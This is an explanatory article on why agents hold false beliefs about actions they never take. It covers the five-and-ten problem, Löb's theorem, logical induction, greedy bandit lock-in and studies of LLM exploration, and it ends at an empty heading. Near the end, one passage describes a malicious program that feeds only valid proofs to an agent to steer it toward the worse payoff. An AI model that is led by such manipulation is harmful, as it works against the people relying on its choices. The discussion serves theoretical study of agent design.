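# Forced exploration as a remedy for false beliefs about untaken actions, in reinforcement learners and logical-induction agents

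## Why an agent can be wrong about actions it never takes

Forced exploration is a rule that makes an agent sometimes take an action other than the one it rates best. Designers add it because an agent gathers evidence only about the actions it takes, so if it wrongly rates an action low, it may never get the evidence that would correct the mistake. This problem arises in reinforcement learning, where a program learns which actions bring high numerical rewards, and in a branch of decision theory that studies agents able to reason about their own code.

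The simplest example is the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it wants only to get as much money as possible. It takes the five because it believes that taking the ten would pay nothing. This is false, but the agent never takes the ten, so it never sees evidence against the belief. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, shows that this can happen even in a very simple environment. In its version of the problem, the environment is a short program that pays out whichever bill the agent picks. The agent can still take the five even though it can reason about the program's full source code.

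An agent chooses by comparing estimates for all its options, but its experience covers only the option it takes. A pupil who is told the right answer learns something even from a wrong guess, whereas an agent that learns from rewards sees only the reward for its own action.

In reinforcement learning, an *action value* is the reward the agent expects from taking a given action. The simplest way to estimate it is to divide the total reward received from the action by the number of times the agent has taken it. For an untried action this is zero divided by zero, so the programmer has to choose a starting value. A *greedy* agent always takes the action with the highest current value. If it has tried the five once and the starting value for the ten is zero, it compares $5 with $0 and takes the five on this round and every later one. Its value for the five is accurate, but its value for the ten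 stays at zero because it never takes the ten. *Exploration* means taking actions that do not currently have the highest value in order to learn what rewards they give.

A counterfactual is a claim about what would happen under a condition that does not hold, such as "if I took the ten, I would get nothing". Demski and Garrabrant call a counterfactual *spurious* when it wrongly marks an action as bad and the agent's avoidance of that action keeps the mistake in place. In a learner, avoidance cuts off the feedback that could correct the mistake. In an agent that reasons by formal proof, avoidance makes the claim true in classical logic, which counts "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false. An agent that takes the five therefore satisfies both "if it takes the ten, it gets nothing" and "if it takes the ten, it gets a million dollars". The Alignment Forum's entry on *Spurious Counterfactuals*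 gives the example of an agent at a fork that knows it goes left and can therefore validly derive that going right would yield a utility of minus ten. Löb's theorem, a result about systems that reason about their own proofs, explains how an agent can prove such a sentence before it has decided anything. The sentence is logically true, but it doesn't help the agent work out how much the ten would pay, which it needs to know to choose.

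The wiki entry *5-and-10* describes a more human-sounding way to reach the same result. The agent supposes that it will choose the five. It recalls that it always chooses the larger sum, infers that five dollars must be the larger sum, and chooses the five. The agent has used its own competence as evidence about the bills, but that competence was supposed to come from judging the bills correctly.

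### Conditioning on an action of probability zero

Decision theory has a counterpart to the action value, *conditional expected utility*. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. The expected utility of an action A averages the utilities of the outcomes that A might have, weighting each by its probability given A:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S),

where S runs over the possible states of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the usual definition of the conditional probability, P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A), with the proviso that P(A) is not zero.

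An agent that is certain of its own choice breaks the proviso. Let A be "the agent takes the ten" and B "the agent gets ten dollars", and suppose the agent is certain that it will take the five. Then P(A) = 0. The combination of A and B cannot be more probable than A alone, so P(B and A) = 0 as well, and

P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A) = 0/0.

P(B | A) multiplied by P(A) must equal P(B and A). When P(A) is zero, P(B and A) is also zero, so any value of P(B | A) satisfies the equation. If the agent is certain it won't take the ten, its beliefs about what it will do and what will happen are equally consistent with the ten paying ten dollars and with it paying nothing.

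Hájek (2003) blames this problem on the ratio formula. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, he argues that a conditional probability can be definite even when the condition has probability zero, so we should take conditional probability as basic and analyze ordinary probability in terms of it. An agent built this way would have a number for the ten, but if it never takes the ten, it has no experience to check that number against.

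Isaac Levi's more radical solution, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a deliberating agent has no degrees of belief about which act it will perform, so it never assigns an act probability zero. James Joyce replies that a deliberating agent may sensibly assign probabilities to any event, including its own acts. Levi's position is hard to maintain for the agents discussed here, because standard Bayesian models give probability 1 to every logical truth, and what a known program will output is a logical truth. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a Bayesian agent that knows its own code should therefore also know its own action.

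Because hardware can fail, a physical agent may never be quite certain what it will do. A tiny positive P(A) makes the formula defined again, but the result can be badly misleading. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. A damaged agent would do badly for many other reasons, so going right looks terrible, and if that is why the agent keeps left, its reasoning has gone wrong. The same thing can happen with the bills. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to taking the ten, and nine-tenths of that probability belongs to malfunctions in which it grabs the bill and then destroys it. The expected payoff given that it takes the ten is 0.1 × $10 = $1. The arithmetic is correct, but the agent takes the five because its estimate mostly reflects the value of the ten to a broken agent.

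The agent would do better with evidence from occasions when a working agent takes the ten, and two families of remedy try to provide it. Under *ε-exploration*, the agent takes a random or pseudorandom action with a small probability ε (epsilon), whatever its estimates, so it keeps collecting evidence about every action. Under the *chicken rule* and its probabilistic variants, an agent that becomes certain, or nearly certain, that it will not take some action must take that action at once.

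### Logical induction

Few agents can work out in advance everything that follows from their own code, so most are uncertain about what their own program will output, which is a matter of logic. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain of everything that follows from the same axioms, including digits of π that nobody has calculated.

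*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces this demand with a weaker one, stated in terms of a market. Every sentence of a formal language has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probabilities are the prices at which it must buy and sell, so a price of 50 cents on day *n* means that it gives the sentence a probability of one half that day. A slow *deductive process* publishes a few more theorems each day. The reasoner bets against *traders*, which are strategies that take in the day and the history of prices and output orders to buy and sell. Only traders that a computer can run in time polynomial in *n* count.

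Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the deductive process publishes a proof, the trader risks another 50 cents each day. After that, each new share still costs 50 cents but is worth a dollar, so the trader's possible losses are limited while its gains grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues define *exploitation* by valuing a trader's holdings each day in every world consistent with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values are bounded below but not above. A *logical inductor* is a market that no efficient trader exploits, and the main theorem is that a computable one exists for any deductive process.

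The criterion implies that prices must come to reflect any pattern in the truths of logic that an efficient trader can spot, since otherwise the trader would get rich by exploiting it. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. A logical inductor learns to expect one of those outputs on each new input, long before anyone could finish running the program. If the digits of π are as hard to predict as they look, it also learns to assign a probability of about 10 percent to a distant digit being 7.

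Two features of such a market matter when an agent uses it to make decisions. First, formal sentences can describe what programs do, so "this agent outputs 10" has a price, and that price is the market's belief about the choice the agent is using it to make. Second, sentences about the market's own prices also have prices. This can lead to paradox, as with a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the paradox by requiring a trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so that between a price at which it buys and a price at which it sells there is always one at which it does neither.

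A logical inductor is not a method for making decisions, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long. The five-and-ten problem raises a further difficulty, because the natural way to bet on what the ten would pay is a *conditional contract*, a bet that lapses if its condition turns out false. If the agent takes the five, every contract on the ten lapses, so a trader who knows that the price is absurd can't profit from it. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) lists this as the first obstacle, under the heading that untaken actions are not observable. An agent that uses a logical inductor to choose between the five and the ten is therefore not guaranteed to learn to take the ten.

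### Newcomb's problem and two decision theories

The five-and-ten problem involves only the agent. The problem gets harder when the environment contains a *predictor*, a part whose behavior depends on a forecast of what the agent will do. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and it may take the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already forecast its choice. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that the agent would take both. The agent knows how the boxes are filled and that the predictor is reliable.

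| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking that action. Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time and utility is measured in dollars. Given that the agent takes one box, the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that it takes both, the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. On the usual account, an EDT agent therefore takes one box.

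Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent chooses the action whose causal effects it expects to be best. The forecast has already been made, so the agent's choice can't change it. If *p* is the probability that the million is already in the opaque box, taking only that box is worth $1,000,000 × *p*. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so a CDT agent takes both.

Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up richer. Causal theorists answer that this odd problem happens to reward irrational people. Ellery Eells argued that causal decision theory and evidential decision theory (EDT) give the same advice here. In his view, the agent's beliefs and desires cause both the forecast and the choice, so an agent who knows its own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the forecast from its choice, and EDT would also recommend taking both boxes. His critics,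 including David Lewis, reply that some agents lack this self-knowledge and that a decision theory should give them the right advice too.

EDT uses P(S | A), which requires P(A) to be positive because P(A) is the denominator. CDT instead uses the probability that S would come about if the agent did A, and Joyce notes that it doesn't need a probability for the act itself. A CDT agent that is certain to take the five can therefore still consider what taking the ten would cause. But if it has to learn about causes from the results of its own actions, it has no more data on the ten than an EDT agent has.

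## How a learner that never explores keeps a false low value

The *multi-armed bandit* is the standard setting for studying this problem in reinforcement learning. On each round, a greedy agent pulls the arm with the highest action value and uses the reward to update only that arm's value.

An agent chooses between two arms. Arm A always gives a reward of 0.5. Arm B gives 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, so it is better on average, at 0.6 a pull. The agent values each arm at the average of the past rewards from that arm. It already has the right value for A, since one pull is enough to learn it. It tries B first, and it chooses B when the two values are equal.

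The agent keeps pulling B as long as B's average is at least 0.5, meaning B has paid at least as often as it has failed. The first time failures outnumber wins, the agent switches to A. A's value then stays at 0.5 because A always pays 0.5, and B's value stays below 0.5 because the agent no longer pulls B. The agent is now in *lock-in*, which means it will never take the underestimated action again and so will never correct the estimate.

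To see how likely this is, let *h* be the probability that failures ever outnumber wins. The first pull fails with probability 0.4, and the agent switches at once. With probability 0.6 the first pull wins, and B is one win ahead. Failures then have to draw level, which happens with probability *h*, and after that go one ahead, which again happens with probability *h*. So

h = 0.4 + 0.6 × h²,

which has the solutions 1 and 2/3. B wins more often than it fails, so its lead tends to grow and there is some chance that it never falls behind. That rules out 1 and leaves h = 0.4/0.6 = 2/3.

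Two-thirds of agents therefore abandon B, the better arm, for good. Forty percent of all agents do so after a single pull, and those that abandon B pull it only five times on average. After that, they lose an average of 0.1 per round. Over 10,000 rounds, the expected loss per agent is nearly 2/3 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 667, and it grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Why overestimates disappear and underestimates last

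Now suppose B gives a reward with probability 0.4, which makes it worse than A. The agent may still overrate B, because if the first pull gives a reward, it estimates B's value at 1 and pulls B again. But each pull adds evidence, and failures are certain to outnumber rewards eventually, after five pulls on average. The agent then correctly settles on A. Its expected total loss from trying B is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, compared with nearly 667 when the agent could underrate a good arm.

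An agent that overestimates an action takes it and gets evidence that corrects the estimate, while an agent that underestimates the action avoids it and gets no such evidence. Across many such agents, the estimates are therefore too low on average, even though every reward they see is a fair sample. In the original game, where B is worth 0.6, the agents' final estimates for B average about 0.31. The third of the agents that stay with B end up at 0.6, and the rest are stuck below 0.5, most of them at zero.

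The organization theorists Jerker Denrell and James March named this the *hot-stove effect* in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too. They showed that learning from one's own results creates a bias against risky and unfamiliar options. A related idea in game theory is Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's *self-confirming equilibrium* (1993), in which each player acts optimally on beliefs that fit everything they observe but may be false about moves that nobody makes.

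### How a low value spreads in Q-learning

In a bandit problem, pulling an arm has no effect on later rounds. In most reinforcement learning problems an action also changes the agent's situation, or *state*, and with it the actions that are available next. *Q-learning* is a standard method for such problems. It keeps a value Q(s, a) for each action *a* in each state *s*. After taking the action, receiving a reward *r* and arriving in a new state *s′*, the agent updates that value:

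Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here α sets the step size, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The maximum runs over the actions *a′* available in the new state. An action's value therefore depends on the values of the actions that follow it, and errors in those values spread back to it.

Suppose an agent starts in front of two doors. The left door gives a reward of 0.7 and ends the game. The right door gives no reward and leads to a room with two levers. The first lever gives 0.5 and the second gives 1. Rewards are undiscounted (γ = 1). The agent has been in the room but has pulled only the first lever, so its estimate for the second is still the initial value of zero. The highest estimate in the room is then 0.5, and the updates move the estimate for the right door toward 0.5. Since this is less than 0.7, the agent takes the left door from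 then on, although the right door followed by the second lever would give it 1.

This makes lock-in harder to undo than in the bandit. Choosing randomly between the levers would no longer help, because the agent never enters the room. It has to take the right door and then pull the second lever in the same game, even though its value estimates favor the other option each time. If it makes each of these choices with probability 0.05, it makes both in one game in 400 on average. The longer the chain of actions required, the less often the agent completes it.

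### How often greedy agents fail

Economists studied this problem in the theory of pricing. A shop that charges one price learns how many customers buy at that price and nothing about the others. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller that chooses from a finite set of prices and follows the best possible policy over an unlimited future. He showed that the seller is not certain to learn the true demand. The seller weighs what it would learn from a price against the profit it would give up, so it isn't greedy. But it values future profits less than present ones, so at some point another experiment may not be worth the lost profit, and the seller can settle on the wrong price without any mistake in its reasoning.

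Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, proved what they describe as the first general results on how the greedy algorithm fails. Earlier results covered only special cases. They model a website where customers arrive one at a time, read all earlier reviews of two products, buy the one with the better average and leave a review. Each customer buys once and has no reason to experiment for the benefit of later customers, so together they behave like one greedy agent.

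Each product starts with N₀ reviews. Banihashem and colleagues show that when the difference in quality, Δ, is small compared with 1/√N₀, the probability that no later customer ever buys the better product is at least a constant times 1/√N₀. A hundred times as many initial reviews would reduce this bound only tenfold. This failure is far more likely than every initial review of the better product being bad. If 60 percent of its buyers are satisfied and there are 100 reviews, the probability that all of them are bad is 0.4 to the power of 100, which is practically zero. When Δ is larger, the bound falls exponentially with N₀Δ², since the initial reviews are then usually enough to identify the better product.

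The result also covers customers who rate each product anywhere inside a confidence interval, a range around the average that narrows as reviews accumulate. As long as the parameter that sets the interval's width does not grow with the number of customers, the probability of failure stays above a fixed positive number. Customers who judge products by the bottom of the interval do no better than those who use the average. The group does much better if even a small fraction of customers judge by the top, because they buy the neglected product and supply the missing reviews. A later paper on the same kind of model, *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), stresses that such a group can need exploration even when individual agents explore for themselves.

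In these models, the reward from one arm gives no information about the reward from another. Many real problems have more structure. For example, a shop may know that demand falls steadily as the price rises. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out exactly when a greedy agent succeeds in such problems. Their agent has a finite list of *reward functions*, one of which is true. Each function assigns an average reward to every action. On every round, the agent picks the function that best fits its data and takes the action with the highest average reward under that function.

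Success depends on whether the list contains a *decoy*, a false reward function that correctly predicts the reward of its own best action, even though that action is really inferior. In the example with two arms, the true function gives 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B. A function that gives 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B is a decoy. An agent that believes this function will pull A, receive 0.5 every time, and never see evidence against its belief. If the agent knows that the two averages add up to 1.1, the decoy is no longer on the list, and pulling A reveals that B is worth 0.6.

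Slivkins and colleagues prove that if there is no decoy, the greedy agent's *regret*, the reward it loses compared with always taking the best action, grows only logarithmically with time. If there is a decoy, an agent that starts with a single sample of each action has a positive probability of taking the decoy's action forever, so its expected regret grows in proportion to time, as in the example with the 667. The theorem extends to reinforcement learning with several states. It doesn't show that failure is common, because the probability of getting stuck can be very small. But decoys are common. For example, almost every problem in which rewards depend linearly on the features of an action has one.

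### When greedy agents succeed

Designers would often prefer a greedy agent if it were reliable. Slivkins and colleagues point out that exploration gives some users a worse product to benefit later users, and that it makes systems harder to build. Greedy agents do succeed in some settings, all of which provide evidence about underrated actions without deliberate exploration.

The designer can give every action an *optimistic starting value*, higher than any reward the action could actually yield, so that each action looks attractive until the agent has tried it. This fully solves the five-and-ten problem, because each bill's payoff never changes. If both bills start at $100, the agent takes one, lowers its estimate of that bill, takes the other, and then settles on the ten.

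With random rewards, optimism makes lock-in less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the first real reward replaces arm B's optimistic starting value, the optimism only guarantees one pull, which the agent in the example already makes. The designer can give the optimism more weight by starting B's average with ten imaginary wins. The agent then gives up on B only if failures ever outnumber real wins by eleven, which has probability (2/3)¹¹, or about 1.2 percent. The expected loss over 10,000 rounds falls from nearly 667 to less than 12.

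A large number of good arms can also replace exploration. Suppose there are ten independent copies of arm B beside arm A, and the agent tries them all. It ends up on A only if its estimate for every copy falls below 0.5 at some point, which happens with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7 percent. The agent still abandons most of the copies that give poor early results, but it needs only one copy that doesn't give them. Banihashem and colleagues cite similar results for problems in which the number of arms is large compared with the square root of the number of rounds. This does not help an agent with only two options, as in the five-and-ten problem.

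Varied circumstances can have the same effect. For example, a website might recommend articles to readers of different ages, where each article's appeal rises or falls linearly with age. If the site underrates an article, the article may still look like the best choice for the oldest or youngest readers. The site shows it to them, and because the relation is linear, their reactions correct the estimate for everyone. Several groups of researchers have proved that greedy agents do well under such conditions. But Slivkins and colleagues find that the greedy agent may fail if the readers differ in too few ways. It also fails in almost every problem if the site can assume only that similar readers have similar tastes, because what it learns about one reader then applies only to similar readers.

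### Language models that choose between options

Large language models aren't programmed to be greedy, so it is an open question whether they will get stuck in the same way. Researchers test this by describing a bandit problem in the prompt, listing the choices and rewards so far, and asking for the next choice. The model's parameters stay fixed, so it can learn only from the prompt.

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 problems of this kind. The main problem had five buttons, of which the best gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. The researchers counted *suffix failures*, which are runs in which the model never chooses the best button again after some early point. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 failed this way in more than 60 percent of 20 runs of 500 rounds each.

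In 48 percent of 100-round runs, the greedy algorithm never chose the best button in the second half. This happened in 2 percent of runs with the *upper confidence bound* method (UCB), which adds a bonus to the value of actions it has tried less often. The only combination of model and prompt that worked in the researchers' tests was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a ready-made table of averages and a request to reason step by step. When they replaced the table with the raw list of rewards, the failure rate over 40 runs rose from 3 to 12 percent.

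GPT-4 ended up like a greedy agent even though, with the plain prompt, it followed the greedy rule of choosing the button with the best average on only about half of the rounds. Sampling its answers more randomly was not enough to prevent failures, which went from 50 to 40 percent of ten runs, a difference that could easily be chance. Asking the model for a probability for each button removed the suffix failures, but the model then kept choosing all the buttons about equally often and hardly used what it had learned.

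Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked more closely at the cause. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model on 64 bandit problems, each with ten arms and 50 rounds. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, tried 40 percent of the arms on average, and the two larger ones, with 9 and 27 billion, tried 65 percent. The models rarely tried a new arm after the first ten rounds. The smallest model tended to repeat whatever action appeared most often in its prompt, even when that action gave low rewards. The largest mostly did not do this and instead favored the best of the arms it had already tried.

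The largest model seems to explore too little even when it can work out which arm to try. Schmied and colleagues asked it to write out the UCB method, do the calculation and act on the result. It identified the right arm in 87 percent of its calculations. When it did, it still chose the best arm among those it had already tried more often (58 percent) than the arm its calculation favored (21 percent). When the models had to try every arm once at the start, the largest performed nearly as well as UCB. This suggests that the models can use evidence well once they have it, and that their main weakness is collecting it.

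Training can reduce the weakness. Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the smallest model further on bandit problems, which raised the share of arms it tried by 12 percentage points. When they added a reward for trying an untried arm, the share rose from about 50 to 70 percent.

Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the finding to a newer model in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* They had Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 repeatedly hand arithmetic questions to one of two other agents, which answered correctly with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. In 30 runs of 50 rounds, all three models mostly settled on one agent within a few rounds and kept to it, and in many runs it was the worse one. Fifty rounds are too few to tell such similar agents apart reliably. Even with 25 questions to each, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.14, larger than the true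 difference of 0.1. The models may have chosen the worse agent through bad luck, but they committed early and stopped collecting evidence when they had almost none.

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested models on search tasks that contain traps. In one task, a model explores a tree of hidden rewards, where some branches start well but hardly improve, while others start badly and end much higher. Only the best reward found counts, so a poor find just uses up one of the model's limited queries. GPT-5 reached 58 percent of the maximum with 36 queries and 77 percent with 60. A few lines of code that mix random and promising choices reached 94 and 97 percent. The small model Qwen3-4B did much better than GPT-5 on this task, so the weakness does not consistently shrink as models get larger.

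JafariRaviz and colleagues also split the same number of queries among several separate attempts and kept the best result. They prove that this can't help an ideal searcher on these tasks, but it did help the models, probably because a fresh attempt isn't tied to an earlier attempt's first promising find.

Two other recent papers report similar behavior. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave language-model agents up to 100 steps in three environments without a task, and found that they explored poorly and that this could even make them worse at a later task. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) dropped two models with 8 billion parameters from its bandit experiments because they explored too little, and kept larger ones. The failure rates that Choi and JafariRaviz report may not hold for current systems, because the newest model they tested is GPT-5 and OpenAI has since released much stronger ones.

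### Learners that adjust probabilities instead of values

The greedy bandit agent and the Q-learner choose by comparing values, whereas a *policy-gradient* learner keeps a probability for each action and picks its action at random according to those probabilities. It then raises the probability of an action that does better than the learner's average and lowers the probability of one that does worse. The difference from the average is the action's *advantage*. If arm B fails on its first pull, a policy-gradient learner makes B somewhat less probable but will still pull it sometimes. It therefore explores without a separate exploration rule and never strictly reaches lock-in.

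In the usual policy-gradient design, the learner keeps a score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The expected change in an action's score is then proportional to its probability times its advantage. If the learner takes an excellent action once in 1,000 tries, that action's score rises at a thousandth of the rate that its advantage alone would give. An action that gave poor results early on by chance can therefore stay rare for a very long time.

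This matters for language models trained on mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more probable. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, used eight answers per problem. Suppose only one approach solves a problem and the model uses it once in 1,000 answers. The chance that it appears among the eight is about 0.8 percent. If all eight answers fail, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from them. Cui and colleagues therefore left such problems out of the update.

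The researchers used *entropy* to measure how much the models still explored. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many options and zero when it is certain of one. It is 0.69 for a choice between two equally likely options and 0.06 when the probabilities are 99 and 1 percent. Across 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, entropy fell sharply at the start of training and then toward zero. On average, 73 percent of the fall and 76 percent of the improvement in test scores came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. The last two-thirds of training brought less than 7 percent of the improvement.

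Cui and colleagues found that the test score *R* closely follows the entropy *H*:

R = −a × exp(H) + b,

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model and set of training data. When entropy reaches zero, the score reaches a ceiling of b − a. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the scores of Qwen2.5 models over the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point. The ceiling can therefore be estimated early in training.

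A close fit between entropy and scores doesn't prove that lost exploration causes the ceiling, because a model that has learned the right method should also become more certain. Changing the entropy directly is a better test. Cui and colleagues showed that entropy falls when training strengthens choices that are already probable and rises when it strengthens rare choices that turn out well, so they limited the updates that reduce entropy most. According to *Recipe*, a documentation page for verl, the software library they used, this improved average results over the standard method by 2.0 percent for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 6.4 percent for one with 32 billion. Some of the ceiling therefore seems to come from lost exploration. Cui and colleagues add that researchers who used other models or training data have seen different patterns of entropy.

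Making the model's answers more random appears to be a weaker remedy. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), which studies this type of training, cites evidence that sampling more randomly delays the fall in entropy but doesn't prevent it. Low entropy is also weak evidence that a model is right. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a model's confidence matches its accuracy less well as entropy falls.

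## How agents that reason by proof or by logical market reach the same state

A greedy learner keeps a falsely low estimate of an action's value because it never takes the action and so never sees the reward. An agent with a full description of its environment should be able to work out each action's reward without trying it. But such an agent can still take the five instead of the ten, and in one design it does so because of a valid proof.

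### An agent that proves the ten pays nothing

Demski and Garrabrant's example has two short programs. The agent, A(), outputs the bill it takes, and the universe, U(), outputs the payoff.

```
Agent A():
    spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds a proof with x > y: return 5
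    otherwise: return 10

Universe U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5: return 5
```

The programs can refer to their own and each other's code through *quining*, a technique that lets a program contain a description of itself. The arrow means "if ... then" in the sense of classical logic.

The agent takes the five only if it finds a proof that the five pays more; otherwise it takes the ten. If the search runs for long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the five, even though the five doesn't pay more.

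The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable" in some formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Löb's theorem is:

If the system proves □P → P, then the system proves P.

Löb showed that the system can prove □P → P only when it can prove P itself. This is surprising because □P → P means only that if P has a proof, then P is true, which one would hope to be able to say of every sentence.

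His proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. The system can then also prove that L is provable, and from these two facts it can prove P. If the system has already proved □P → P, then P follows. The system has therefore proved that if L is provable, then P. This is equivalent to L, so the system can prove L too. Since L is provable, P follows.

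To apply the theorem to the agent, let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent's search finds a proof of P. Here x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent takes the five.
3. The universe pays 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent doesn't take the ten, so the second half of P has a false condition and is true as well.
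5. So if P is provable, P is true.

Each step follows from the code of the two programs, so the formal system can prove □P → P by the same argument. By Löb's theorem, it then proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Löb's theorem places no limit on the length of proofs, but a real proof search has to stop at some point. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proves a version of the theorem for systems with limited memory and time, so limited resources alone don't remove the problem.

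The agent can also prove that taking the ten pays 10, since this follows from the universe's code. The two results don't contradict each other, because both are about a case that never occurs. But proving the true payoff doesn't change the agent's choice, because the agent takes the ten only if it finds no proof in favor of the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call the error stable because more thinking can't correct it. An agent with very little time would find no proof and take the ten by default. With more time, it can find the spurious proof, which contains no mistake for further thinking to discover.

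Löb's theorem appears in many problems of this kind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) announces an introduction to the subject by Patrick LaVictoire, who explains that the theorem illustrates the basic self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* reduces the agent's behavior to a simpler rule: "if I can prove that I will take the five, I take the five." By Löb's theorem, any agent with a rule like this will take the action, however bad it is.

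### Why the agent doesn't prove the opposite

The same argument might seem to show that the agent takes the ten. Let Q be the sentence "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 10, and if it takes the five, it gets 0". If Q were provable, would the agent take the ten?

Eigil Rischel explains why this argument fails in a comment on *Decision Theory* (2018), abramdemski and Garrabrant's online version of part of the survey. The agent takes the five if it finds a proof in favor of the five, and takes the ten only if it finds no such proof. A proof of Q would rule out a proof in favor of the five only if the formal system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so it can't complete the argument for the ten.

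The agent takes the five because of how the programmer wrote it, and Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making the ten the default. A fairer agent would look for any proof about what the two bills pay and act on the first one it found. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the argument fails at step 2 for such an agent. A proof of P may exist, but the agent might first find a proof that favors the ten and stop there. The post adds that an agent which ignores every proof except the one for the five has been built to take the five.

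The objection is right that the existence of a proof isn't enough. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, makes the same point and works out its consequences. In updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations. His agent has a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that tells it whether any given sentence is provable. For each action, the agent checks the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one for which "if I take this action, I get this payoff" is provable. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

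Benson-Tilsen proves that this agent's choice depends only on the true payoffs and on the payoff it checks first for each action. Consider an agent that checks 5 first for the five and 0 first for the ten. If it is provable that the agent won't take the ten, then "if I take the ten, I get 0" is also provable, because its condition is provably false. The agent then records 5 for the five and 0 for the ten, and doesn't take the ten. So if it is provable that the agent won't take the ten, it won't. Because this implication is itself provable, it follows by Löb's theorem that the agent won't take the ten. An agent that differs only in checking 10 first for the ten records 10 and takes the ten.

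A programmer could easily choose a bad search order by accident. In the comments on *Decision Theory*, Demski says that people who build theorem provers usually think of the proofs as fixed and don't expect the search order to affect which theorems are true. He also says that someone once seriously proposed a design like the agent above.

Looking for short proofs first solves the simple version, because the proof that each bill pays its face value is very short. But this doesn't work in general. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, considers adding a long calculation to the part of the universe's code that pays 10. A genuine proof that the ten is better then gets longer, because it has to follow the whole calculation. The spurious proof stays about the same length, because it shows that the agent never reaches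 that part of the code and so can skip the calculation.

In the post's main example, an agent receives proofs from another program and checks each one before acting on it. A malicious program can still use only valid proofs to make the agent take an action worth 5 over one worth 10. The agent is misled by a true sentence that gives no information about what the other action would have yielded.

The problem disappears if the agent ignores its own source code and reasons only about the universe, treating it as a function from actions to payoffs. Demski agrees that this works in the five-and-ten problem. Benson-Tilsen makes a similar observation about his own agent, but he wants to understand agents that can recognize copies of themselves by logical deduction. Such an agent has to reason about what follows from its own program's output, which makes spurious proofs possible again.

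### A market where a wrong price costs nothing

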